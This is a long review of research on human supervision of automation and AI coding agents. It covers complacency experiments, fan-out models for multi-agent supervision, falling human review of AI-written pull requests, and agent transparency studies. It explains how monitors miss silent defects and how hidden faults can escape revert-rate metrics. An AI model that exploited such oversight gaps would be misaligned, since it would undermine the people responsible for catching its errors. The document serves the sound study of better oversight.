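If the only goal is to get the most answers right, people should follow the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than they are in the time they have. A deadline lowers a person's chance of being right but not the AI's, so people have more reason to rely on it. Without a time limit, Shaw and Nave's participants solved 47% of the baseline puzzles, about as many as they would have by copying a chatbot that is right half the time. With 30 seconds, they solved 33%, far fewer than they would have by copying it.

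Participants in the face experiment relied on the system too little. They would have been right 92.3% of the time if they had always accepted its verdict, but they were right no more than 80% of the time at any of the three viewing times. They overruled many correct verdicts and failed to correct many of the wrong ones.

But a border officer who always accepts the system's verdict catches none of its mistakes, and catching them may be the reason for having an officer there. Average accuracy is the wrong measure for that job. Someone reviewing an agent's code is in the same position, because a deadline leaves less time to check but doesn't make a silent defect less harmful. If there isn't time for a proper check, the reviewer can at least say so, or delay the work that would do the most damage if wrong.

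As a compromise, Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time when the AI was likely to be wrong. In their second experiment, with 479 people, one group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. When a low-confidence prediction was wrong, this group answered correctly 37.5% of the time, hardly more than the 36.4% for people who had about 18 seconds for every case. Another group with the same timing also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and got 43.8% of these cases right. No group saw the confidence label without the change in timing, so the label may account for most of the improvement. People who had 25 seconds and never saw the AI's prediction got 61.8% of the same cases right.

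## What happens when supervision is one of several tasks?

People who supervise automated systems usually have other work, such as talking to air traffic control or answering email. Even without a deadline, they can neglect the automated work because their other tasks take attention away from it.

Much of the research on this problem grew out of a flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used the simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

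For some participants, the routine detected the same percentage of malfunctions throughout, either low or high. For others, the percentage alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed.

People were worst at detecting failures when they had other tasks and the automation's reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability was constant, so the failures were easy enough to see for someone watching for them. Overload alone cannot explain the result, because people whose automation varied in reliability had the same manual tasks and did much better.

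These participants had many failures to catch, whereas a real system may fail once in several months. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people would notice a single failure. One group watched an automated display while doing manual tasks, another watched only the display, and a third did a much simpler vigilance task. People were less likely to notice the failure when it came later in the 30-minute session.

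*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) also tested a single failure, but over three sessions. Participants controlled a simulated flight by hand while watching several aircraft displays. Their monitoring got worse as they gained experience with the system, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired it. These results give little reason to hope that supervisors will become more careful once they know an automated system well.

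### Why attention moves to the other task

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explained these results in terms of attention. Steering by hand requires constant action and gives constant feedback. If a pilot stops steering for a few seconds, the aircraft drifts off course, and the pilot sees the effect of any correction at once. A reliable automated gauge requires no action and usually looks the same whether or not anyone has checked it, so the pilot's attention moves towards the steering.

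The shift can also reinforce itself. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a loop in which good advice raises trust, so people check less. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages them to check even less. A failure of the automation has the opposite effect, and a stronger one. In one of the paper's experiments, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost after a single wrong one.

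The loop describes people's trust better than their checking. In another experiment, over three 40-minute blocks, participants looked at fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential for checking a diagnosis, but they kept looking at about 94% of the essential ones. This looks more like learning to check efficiently than becoming careless.

Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence that a demanding manual task draws attention away from automation. In *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace* (Karpinsky et al., 2018), people steered by hand while an unreliable alarm system helped them monitor gauges. When the steering was harder, they spent less time looking at the part of the screen that the alarm system monitored.

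In *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) repeated this with a third job, keeping fuel tanks topped up by hand. An alarm light turned red to signal that an engine gauge had reached its limit, but 30% of the alarms were false. The analysis covers 34 students, who each did one 20-minute block with easier steering and one with harder steering.

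| Share of time spent looking at | Easier steering | Harder steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | 32% | 46% |
| Engine gauges and alarm | 13% | 11% |
| Fuel | 45% | 36% |

When steering was harder, people responded to real alarms about half a second later and made errors on 9% of them instead of 6%. They managed the fuel just as well as before.

These figures support only part of the attention account. People clearly looked at the steering task more when it was harder, but most of the extra time came from the fuel task, which had no automation. Time on the gauges fell by about 15%, and time on the fuel task fell by 20%. If people mainly take attention away from automated tasks, time on the gauges should have fallen by a larger percentage. Perhaps people don't leave the gauges to an alarm that is wrong 30% of the time.

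Instructions had a larger effect on errors than difficulty did. Sato and colleagues told half of the participants to steer better than they had in practice, and allowed the others to steer worse. Those who had to put steering first looked at the gauges 10% of the time and made errors on 11% of real alarms. The others looked at them 14% of the time and made errors on 3%. Where people look depends partly on what they think they are supposed to achieve, which is consistent with a focus on task completion guiding their attention. A developer whose manager counts only finished features has a similar reason to watch the agent less.

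People also differ in ways that a shift of attention between tasks can't explain. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes an experiment in which 40 students steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated system. Those whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency towards complacency did worse at both monitoring and steering. If they had only moved their attention from the automation to the steering, they should have steered better than the others.

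### Do busy people look away because they trust the automation?

The evidence that trust explains this is mixed. In two experiments by Karpinsky and colleagues, participants looked at the alarm system less when steering was harder, but they also said they trusted it less. A statistical analysis of the first experiment suggested that trust linked the difficulty of steering to where people looked, but the second experiment did not replicate this.

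Sato and colleagues suspect the reverse, that people who watch a system less see too little of it to judge it well. In their experiment, harder steering lowered trust from about 46 to 40 out of 60 among people who were allowed to steer worse, but made no difference among those who had to put steering first. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much the harder steering drew their eyes from the gauges, so people can apparently look away from a system without trusting it any more or less.

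It is uncertain even whether a high workload raises or lowers trust in automation. An earlier experiment was published as *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (2020), but Sato and colleagues cite it as showing that a high workload lowers trust when people perceive high risk.

When people have several tasks, the automation's reliability seems to affect their monitoring more consistently than their trust in it does. In *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), people monitored automation worse when it was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable, and their trust in it appeared to matter little. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) did find poorer monitoring among people who reported more trust. But trust also rose with reliability, so it is hard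 to tell how much of the poorer monitoring was due to trust. Bailey's dissertation describes two experiments that closely match those of Bailey and Scerbo.

### Looking without taking in

A supervisor who looks at the right display may still not notice what it shows. Manzey and colleagues showed how this can happen in experiments where engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on, and an automated aid displayed a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. They had trained for hours, passed a test on the system and been explicitly warned to check the aid's diagnoses.

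In the first experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Another 14 people had the same two side tasks but no aid, and 13 of them identified the same fault correctly. So the side tasks alone did not make the fault too hard to find.

Eleven of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error. According to the log, people who accepted the diagnosis moved through the readings at the same pace as when the aid had been right, while those who rejected it spent longer than usual on each reading, apparently because something did not fit.

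The second experiment tested whether participants remembered the readings they had opened. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 11 of 88 people accepted it. The researchers immediately asked participants what the readings had shown. Five of the 11 had opened every necessary reading, but four of those five could not report them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the display had shown a much lower one. Of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they needed.

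Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It resembles Bainbridge's observation that operators can copy readings into a log without noticing them. Manzey and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which pilots in a simulator looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode but still made errors about the mode.

The evidence for this effect comes from very few people and has other possible explanations. The three who remembered a normal flow may have noticed the low value and then misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. Everyone in both experiments had side tasks, so the results can't show that divided attention was the cause. Someone with no other work might click through the readings just as mechanically after 18 correct diagnoses.

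They do show that a log of what people opened can overstate their engagement, much as counts of checks did in the experiment with planted faults.

The first life-support experiment suggests that people also think less when their approval completes the task. Some aids left the student to carry out the repair, but the most automated one did the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Students with this aid took about 21 seconds to issue the correct repair order, compared with about 28 seconds for students with the other aids, although the diagnoses were equally good. They were also better at recording the carbon dioxide level on time. They were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis, so saving most of that time may have done no harm.

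### Checks that require comparison

Other tasks disrupt some kinds of check more than others. Bailey and Scerbo found that the complexity of the monitoring task strongly affected performance, and that people were worse at monitoring displays that demanded more thought. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people looked at 97.6% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis required only two. When they also had to test the system by changing something, they completed 91.1% of the necessary steps. People using the most automated aid were particularly likely to skip those tests.

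*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) shows a similar difference over time. The study came from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning to automate more of air traffic control. Students watched 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. Sometimes three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to see. At other times, two aircraft on the same flight path had the same altitude, which the students could discover only by comparing numbers.

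Nobody missed the Xs, and people did not become slower to find them, so they were apparently still scanning the screen in the second hour. Without computer help, though, they became slower at putting two pieces of information together, taking an average of 19.8 seconds to notice matching altitudes in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second.

### One problem holds attention while others develop

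Supervisors can also give so much attention to one problem that they neglect the next, which researchers call cognitive lock-up. In December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed near Miami after its crew, who were trying to work out whether the nose landing gear was down, did not notice in time that the plane was losing height. Gawron cites the accident as an example of task distraction.

Gawron also describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents reported between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and the most frequent reason was distraction by another task. Because people file incident reports when something has gone wrong, the reports don't show how often crews deal with a distraction and still monitor everything else properly.

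EHS Today's *Multi-Tasking and Working Memory* describes an experiment on lock-up by Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center. Eighty-five students monitored a simulated flight display and an engine warning display. First the autopilot failed, and then one of three engines did. People with better working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, corrected the first failure quickly and moved on to later failures faster. Working memory and the ability to sustain attention mattered more with each successive failure. These results are correlations, so they don't show that training people's memory would help.

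Lock-up probably happens more often with visible failures than with silent ones, because visible failures capture attention. Suppose a coding agent breaks a website's login page and, in the same set of changes, writes the billing function that ignores refunds. The developer may spend the afternoon repairing the login page and then approve the rest without reading it.

People are better at catching errors that the automation points them towards. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. When the automation failed to flag a problem, they overlooked the error about 2.5 times as often as when it raised a false alarm. A false alarm gives people something specific to check, whereas they have to notice an unflagged problem on their own.

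Participants in that experiment detected fewer automation failures under a high workload. They looked at the three displays about equally and were about equally likely to catch an error on each. They apparently formed a single opinion of the whole system, rather than watching the 70% display more closely and the 95% display less.

### When the expected decline does not appear

The air traffic study also tested for complacency, but its results were much weaker than Thackray and Touchstone expected. Half of their 40 students had a computer aid that flagged aircraft at the same altitude, and the other half had no aid. The aid flagged 22 of 24 such cases, missing one early in the two hours and one near the end. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that students with the aid would come to depend on it and overlook more of the cases it missed than students without it would.

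People with the aid noticed 35 of the 40 missed cases, and people without it noticed 36 of the same 40. Everyone noticed the early case, but 15 of 20 people with the aid and 16 of 20 without it noticed the late one. The long session seems to have done more harm than the aid.

The aid did slow people down at first. They took 28 seconds to notice the first case it missed, twice as long as people who had been searching on their own. By the end, the difference was only two seconds and could have been due to chance. If complacency had built up over the session, one would expect the difference to have grown.

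The result can be reconciled with the 1993 flight simulation. The students in the air traffic study watched a single screen and had no competing manual task, and people in the flight simulation also monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Thackray and Touchstone had also told the students that backing up the aid was an important part of their job, and suggest that this may have kept them attentive. But with only 20 people in each group and two failures per person, their study could have missed a moderate drop in detection.

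Karpinsky and colleagues' results are harder for the attention account to explain, because their participants did have a competing task. Harder steering made participants look less at the automation, but Sato and colleagues report that it did not make them worse at monitoring it. Monitoring did get worse when Sato and colleagues added the fuel task, and they think the extra demand was the reason. People may be able to look at a display somewhat less often without missing much, until yet another task is added. Looking less can also be the right choice for someone with three tasks, which is why Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to calculate how often an ideal operator would look.

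A high workload can also make people more willing to use automation. Gawron describes an experiment by Riley in which students could sort characters into letters and numbers themselves or let an automated system do it while they kept a marker on target. Under normal conditions, 35% used the automation, compared with 50% under a high workload. Handing over a task when busy is reasonable, so this result shows greater reliance but not neglect. In a later experiment, however, a third of the pilots kept using the automation throughout a period when it was failing.

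Such results make it risky to predict from workload alone how a busy person will behave. Parasuraman and Riley concluded in a 1997 review that workload, trust and risk can all affect people's use of automation, but that this use is hard to predict because the factors interact and people differ greatly.

### From gauges to reasons in words

Reading an agent's explanation of itself is quite different from reading a gauge. The life-support aid is the closest comparison, since it gave a conclusion in words that people had to check against evidence. But its diagnosis was short, its users knew exactly which readings to open, and those readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis when it was wrong. A developer reading an agent's summary of its code has no set list of things to check.

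Agents should be easier to supervise than aircraft in one respect. Students in the air traffic study had 90 seconds to notice each event before it disappeared, but code and written reasons stay where they are, so a developer who is busy now can read them properly in an hour. This helps only if the developer comes back to them. If the code seems to work, nothing on the screen reminds the developer to read it, and there is still email to answer and the next feature to work on.

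Written reasons are also slow to check. Someone can see a red light at a glance, but to judge the statement "refunds are now handled", they have to remember the requirement and compare it with what the code does. This is more like comparing altitudes than spotting three Xs. In the monitoring experiments, the more demanding checks suffered most, so other work may impair how well people read reasons more than how well they watch gauges. None of those experiments tested this, however.

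The kind of work a supervisor is doing alongside supervision probably matters too. Sato and colleagues cite a theory by Wickens that tasks interfere less when they draw on different mental resources, and suggest that someone busy with a visual task such as steering might cope better with information in words. A developer writing an email is already using language, so an explanation in words may be harder to take in than a simple diagram or a coloured light.

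Monitoring the flight simulation and supervising AI differ most in how well people do when they have no other work. In the flight simulation, people monitored well once their manual tasks were taken away. But people often fail to use an AI's reasons, or to find an agent's silent defects, even when they have nothing else to do. Giving supervisors fewer other tasks might therefore be enough to get them to watch gauges, but it probably isn't enough to get them to examine an agent's reasons.

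## What happens as one person supervises more agents?

A developer supervising one agent can read its work while it waits. If there are eight, the other seven may stop to ask questions while the developer reads, so the agents compete for attention. Roboticists who wanted one operator to run several robots studied this problem long before coding agents existed, and they devised a formula for how many robots a person could keep busy.

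### The fan-out model

The formula uses two times. Neglect time is how long an agent can work usefully without human attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to understand an agent's situation and respond to it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy. They proposed fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working at once, as one way to measure how much attention the robots demand:

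fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other agents a person can attend to while one agent works alone, and adding 1 counts that agent too.

Suppose a coding agent runs for 12 minutes between stops. If it takes the supervisor four minutes to understand what the agent did and answer it, fan-out is 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4. If the supervisor just glances at the screen and replies within a minute, fan-out is 13. Turning the formula round gives the longest interaction that still keeps every agent working:

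| Number of agents | Longest interaction |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 4 minutes |
| 8 | 1.7 minutes |
| 13 | 1 minute |

A supervisor who spends four minutes on each of eight agents needs 32 minutes to attend to them all. Each agent works for 12 of those minutes, so together the eight do as much as three agents working continuously. Four agents under the same supervisor would produce the same output, so the other four add nothing. If the supervisor cuts each interaction to 1.7 minutes, the eight agents do as much as seven working continuously, which more than doubles output.

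When an agent stops, its supervisor has to notice, remember what the agent was for, find out what it did, decide what it should do next and send a reply. The agent stays idle until it gets the reply, but it restarts just as promptly if the supervisor hasn't found out what it did. Understanding is therefore the step that supervisors can skip without anyone, perhaps even themselves, noticing.

This is an inference from the model, not something the roboticists found. The formula uses a single figure for interaction time, however people spend it. Supervisors could also respond to having too many agents by letting some wait or running fewer.

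It is also hard to observe how people spend the time. A log records when an operator touches the controls, but not when they start thinking about a robot. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measured fan-out and how long robots stayed active, then used the equation to calculate the interaction effort. This estimate still doesn't separate the time spent understanding from the time spent typing.

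Better agents can run for longer between stops, which should raise fan-out. With a neglect time of an hour and an interaction time of four minutes, one person could keep 16 agents busy. That may be realistic for robots, because an operator returning to one mostly needs to know where it is and what is in front of it. But a supervisor who has to answer for an agent's code needs to know about everything it wrote during the hour. If the supervisor needs four minutes to understand every 12 minutes of the agent's work, an hour's work takes 20 minutes to understand, and fan-out is back to four.

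Someone who tried to read everything the agents wrote could supervise far fewer of them. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce about 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. Reading the output therefore takes six to nine times as long as producing it, which puts fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep busy, below 1.2. The true fan-out is higher because agents also spend time running tests and waiting for other programs. Even so, a person who keeps four agents running constantly is almost certainly not reading everything they write.

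### Waiting, switching and losing track

The basic formula is optimistic. It assumes that the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence and never has to deal with a false alarm, as Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*. In practice, three agents may stop in the same minute, and then none for the next ten.

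Cummings and Mitchell, who studied the supervision of pilotless aircraft, added waiting time to the formula in 2008:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs to remember what this one was doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs anything. If such delays add two minutes to each stop in the example above, fan-out falls from four to three. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, adding the waits lowered the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the aircraft were automated enough that the operator only handled exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

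Neglect time also depends partly on the person. An operator returns to a robot when they think it needs attention, which may be well after it does. Someone who trusts an agent too much will leave it alone for longer, and can then run more agents. A high number of agents per person may therefore reflect capable agents, a good interface or a supervisor who doesn't look often enough. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) focused on the first two in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, using neglect tolerance to work out how a robot's autonomy and interface design determine what an operator can do with free time.

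### Experiments with missiles and rescue robots

Several experiments have varied how many vehicles one person supervises. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them in flight to new targets. People with 16 missiles did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation.

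Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance declines noticeably once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. At full fan-out, an operator is busy all the time. If the 70% threshold applied to coding agents, the supervisor who needs four minutes for each agent should run at most two, even though the formula allows four.

In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) gave people 4, 8 or 12 robots to search a simulated disaster site for victims. Those who both steered the robots and controlled their cameras did better with eight robots than with four, but worse with 12 than with eight. With each increase, their workload rose and the results per robot fell. A manager who counted only the victims found would still have called the move from four robots to eight a success.

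Chen, Barnes and Qu (2010) gave operators a software assistant, RoboLeader, that helped plan routes for their robots. They still detected fewer targets and were less aware of the situation with eight robots than with four. Automating part of the work evidently did not free enough attention to make up for the extra robots.

These results fit the account in which attention moves towards whatever demands action. They also show that supervising more vehicles can make people miss things, which the fan-out formula can't show because it only describes how many vehicles stay active. But the limits, such as eight robots or 12 missiles, depend on the task and the interface, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers for coding agents. The experiments also tested whether people knew where things were and spotted what the cameras showed, so they don't show whether operators understood why a robot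 chose its route.

### What happened at Anthropic

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that the company's employees worked. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, the ratio in the research organisation was 19 to 1. The ratios include helper agents that work within the same session and assume that every employee works 40 hours a week, so they don't mean that each person supervises six or 19 agents at once.

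Agents still spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. At that rate, an agent that runs for 12 minutes at a time would wait 48 minutes between runs.

The agents spent four-fifths of the time waiting, which counts somewhat against the inference from the fan-out model. They would have waited less if employees had cut their interactions enough to keep every agent busy. Employees apparently let many agents wait, as they would have to if they wanted to read the work properly. But the agents may also have waited because employees were in meetings, at lunch or busy with other agents, and the waiting time doesn't show how long employees spend on the work when they return to it.

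Letting agents wait may also be sensible. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the report never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If an idle agent does the business little harm, a supervisor has no need to rush through one agent's work to restart another.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take people simply to read what their own agents produce in a week. Hochstein gives the figures:

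| Department | Reading time per week |
| --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours |

An engineer reading for all 168 hours of the week could read about 40% of the material, and one reading for ten hours would cover 2.4%.

Engineers don't need to read everything, however. Much of what an agent writes doesn't matter for long, such as a first attempt that it later discards, and managers don't read every draft their staff write either. Reading is worth the time only where an error is likely enough and harmful enough. On the other hand, the estimate assumes the reading speed for ordinary prose, 250 words per minute, and working out whether a billing function handles refunds correctly takes longer than reading it. The figures show that engineers must be selective, but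 they don't measure whether engineers choose the right 2.4% to read.

The employees now spend some of their time managing agents, which the report calls "meta-work". This includes writing instructions for agents, reviewing plans meant for other agents and building dashboards to monitor them. The share of interactive sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. These figures are rough, because an automatic classifier labelled the sessions using one-line summaries of a sample of chats.

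Meta-work could make engineers engage more with the underlying work, or less. To write a checklist for an agent that reviews billing code, an engineer has to think about refunds, and that thinking then applies to every later change. But engineers who watch a dashboard of green and red lights may learn only which tasks have finished.

Agents also make it hard for a supervisor to decide which request to look at first. One engineer in the report compared them to children who treat an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger as equally urgent. If every request sounds urgent, the supervisor has to open each one to find out whether it matters, which adds to interaction time and probably to approval fatigue.

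The report covers one company, Anthropic, which sells agents and studied itself, and the report gives totals without the underlying data. It also can't isolate the effect of having many agents. One employee spoke of the "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible", so if people there do engage less with their agents' work, the cause could be time pressure rather than the number of agents.

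The report also does not show how well people understand that work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked at the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their use of AI in research and found none that measures what staff understand. They quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's description of bad days, but time sheets and session logs would not have revealed this lack of understanding.

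### A dashboard for several agents

If supervisors lose time noticing stopped agents and remembering what each was for, better tools should help. Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, built one called ParallelPilot. They first interviewed 14 experienced developers and research interns who regularly run several coding agents at once. The interviewees most commonly ran three agents at a time. None had ever run more than eight, not counting one developer's cloud setup, which could spread small jobs across 20 sessions.

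These developers started a second agent mainly because they were waiting for the first. "I don't wanna wait sequentially for things to happen," one said. Another, who ran five or six at a time, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". They could have spent some of the waiting time reading what the first agent had already written, but running more agents left them no time for it. They also failed to notice when agents had stalled, forgot which session was working on which feature and struggled to resume their work after an interruption.

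ParallelPilot adds a planning screen, a record of what each agent has done and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without the tool. With it, they completed work tickets at a 63% higher rate and, at the busiest point, supervised an average of one more agent. They reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort and that they switched between them less. Fourteen of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup.

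In terms of the fan-out model, the tool cuts parts of an interaction that don't help people understand the code, such as looking for the right window. People could use the time saved to read the agent's work or to run another agent, and they seem to have used at least some of it to run another agent.

The study's main results concern finished tickets and participants' own ratings, so it does not show whether participants understood the work better. They rated themselves as more aware of what was going on, but such ratings can be misleading, as the experiment with planted faults showed for confidence. Their ratings of how much control they had and how well they redirected agents did not improve significantly, though with only 16 people the study could have missed a modest improvement. Long and colleagues conclude that making parallel work easier to monitor doesn't by itself make it easier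 to verify.

None of these studies varied the number of coding agents people supervised and then tested what they understood. Researchers could give the same developers one, four and eight agents, plant a silent defect in each agent's work, and ask the developers afterwards what the code does. Until then, the claim that supervisors engage less with each agent as they supervise more of them rests on the reasoning that limited attention must be divided among more agents, on experiments with robots, and on developers' accounts of their own work.

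### More code for each reviewer

Developers often send an agent's code to a colleague for review as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared program. Running more agents therefore creates more work for people who didn't run them. In a survey of 239 people, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% had seen more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. For 57.7%, the increase was moderate or significant.

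Bodkin and colleagues found a similar strain in the records of leading open-source AI projects. The projects produced more code, but human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer for accounts that run automated fleets of agents. This doesn't prove that reviewers stopped caring, because comments per line will fall whenever the amount of code grows faster than the time reviewers have.

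The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked its developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. They came close to the target in April 2026, by which time the firm was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

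Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment. The fan-out model would predict this when the work doubles but the number of reviewers doesn't. However, an approval without comment doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the change.

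### What reverted code can and can't show

Less human attention did not visibly damage the code. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) or in the rate of fixes after merging.

Wilmers and colleagues similarly found that developers at Anthropic were no more likely to delete or revert agent-written code than human-written code. They compared code that the same person had added to the same part of the program in the same month, which removes many differences between projects and programmers.

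These figures are serious evidence that quality does not collapse once people stop reading everything. Some bad code crashes, so a large rise in faults would probably have shown up in at least one of these measures. Perhaps much of the lost human review had found few problems, or the automated reviewers found as many. A supervisor who sees such figures has a reasonable case for checking less, for the same reason that it was sensible to skip a three-minute check on a reliable agent.

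But developers revert a change only after someone finds something wrong with it. If people pay less attention to the code, they may also find fewer of its faults, and the revert rate can then stay flat while the faults increase. In this invented example, output doubles, faults become twice as common and people find them half as often:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
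| Changes with a fault | 50 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Faults that someone finds | 30 (60%) | 60 (30%) |
| Revert rate | 3% | 3% |
| Faults that nobody finds | 20 | 140 |

The two effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence, and neither company's figures show that they did. The example shows only that the revert rate can stay flat while there are many more hidden faults. The billing function that ignores refunds is one such fault, since it passes its tests and may go unnoticed until a customer complains. Even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, doubling the output would double their number.

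How long the changes were tracked also matters. Anthropic's comparison counted deletions within 90 days. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, when the company came close to its target, so the changes from its busiest period had little time to fail.

In the comparison at Anthropic, equal rates of deletion could also mean that the agents' code contained more faults, because people know the code they wrote by hand better and may find more of the faults in it. Developers also choose which work to give agents, so equal rates make the agents look better than they are if they get the easier work, and worse if they get the harder work.

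More merged changes also do not necessarily mean more useful software. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 firms in which agents greatly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software the companies shipped. Keeping eight agents busy may therefore achieve less than the number of finished tasks suggests, even if the code is sound.

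Finally, code can survive without anyone understanding it. A developer who can't tell what a function does has good reason not to delete it, because other code may depend on it. Statistics that measure quality by how much code survives then count that function as good code.

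## Does showing agents' reasoning help a busy supervisor?

A supervisor with eight agents can't read everything they write, but could perhaps read one sentence from each about why it acted. That sentence might show which agent needs attention, or it might only add to the reading. When people have a single decision to make, seeing an AI's reasons often leads them to accept more of its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Military researchers have tested whether reasons are more useful to operators in charge of several robots, and a team at Microsoft has tested ways of showing people what a web-browsing agent did.

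### What an agent can show

Much of the military research uses a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and described in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). It builds on Endsley's theory, in which situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The model divides the information an agent can show into three levels. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

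| Level | What the operator learns | An agent writing the billing function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | "Adding up what each member owes" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Counting approved charges only, since refunds are not charges" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen and how uncertain that is | "Totals should pass the tests. Unsure about members with refunds" |

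Anyone who stops to think about refunds can spot the fault from the second message. The third message draws the reader's attention to refunds even if they hadn't thought of them.

Chen and colleagues allowed that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, rather than all three levels. They expected extra information to increase workload, because operators have to read it. They also didn't expect transparency always to raise trust, since seeing more of an unreliable agent should make people trust it less.

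### Planning for several vehicles

The most encouraging result comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through 24 missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because it didn't fit the commander's intentions or recent intelligence.

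Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, they saw only the plans. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed or its suitability for the job, in a text box and a diagram. The highest level added the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The approximate figures in the first column are based on the results reported in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department.

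| | Plans only | Plans and reasons | Plans, reasons and uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations accepted | about 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | about 55% | 67% | 81% |

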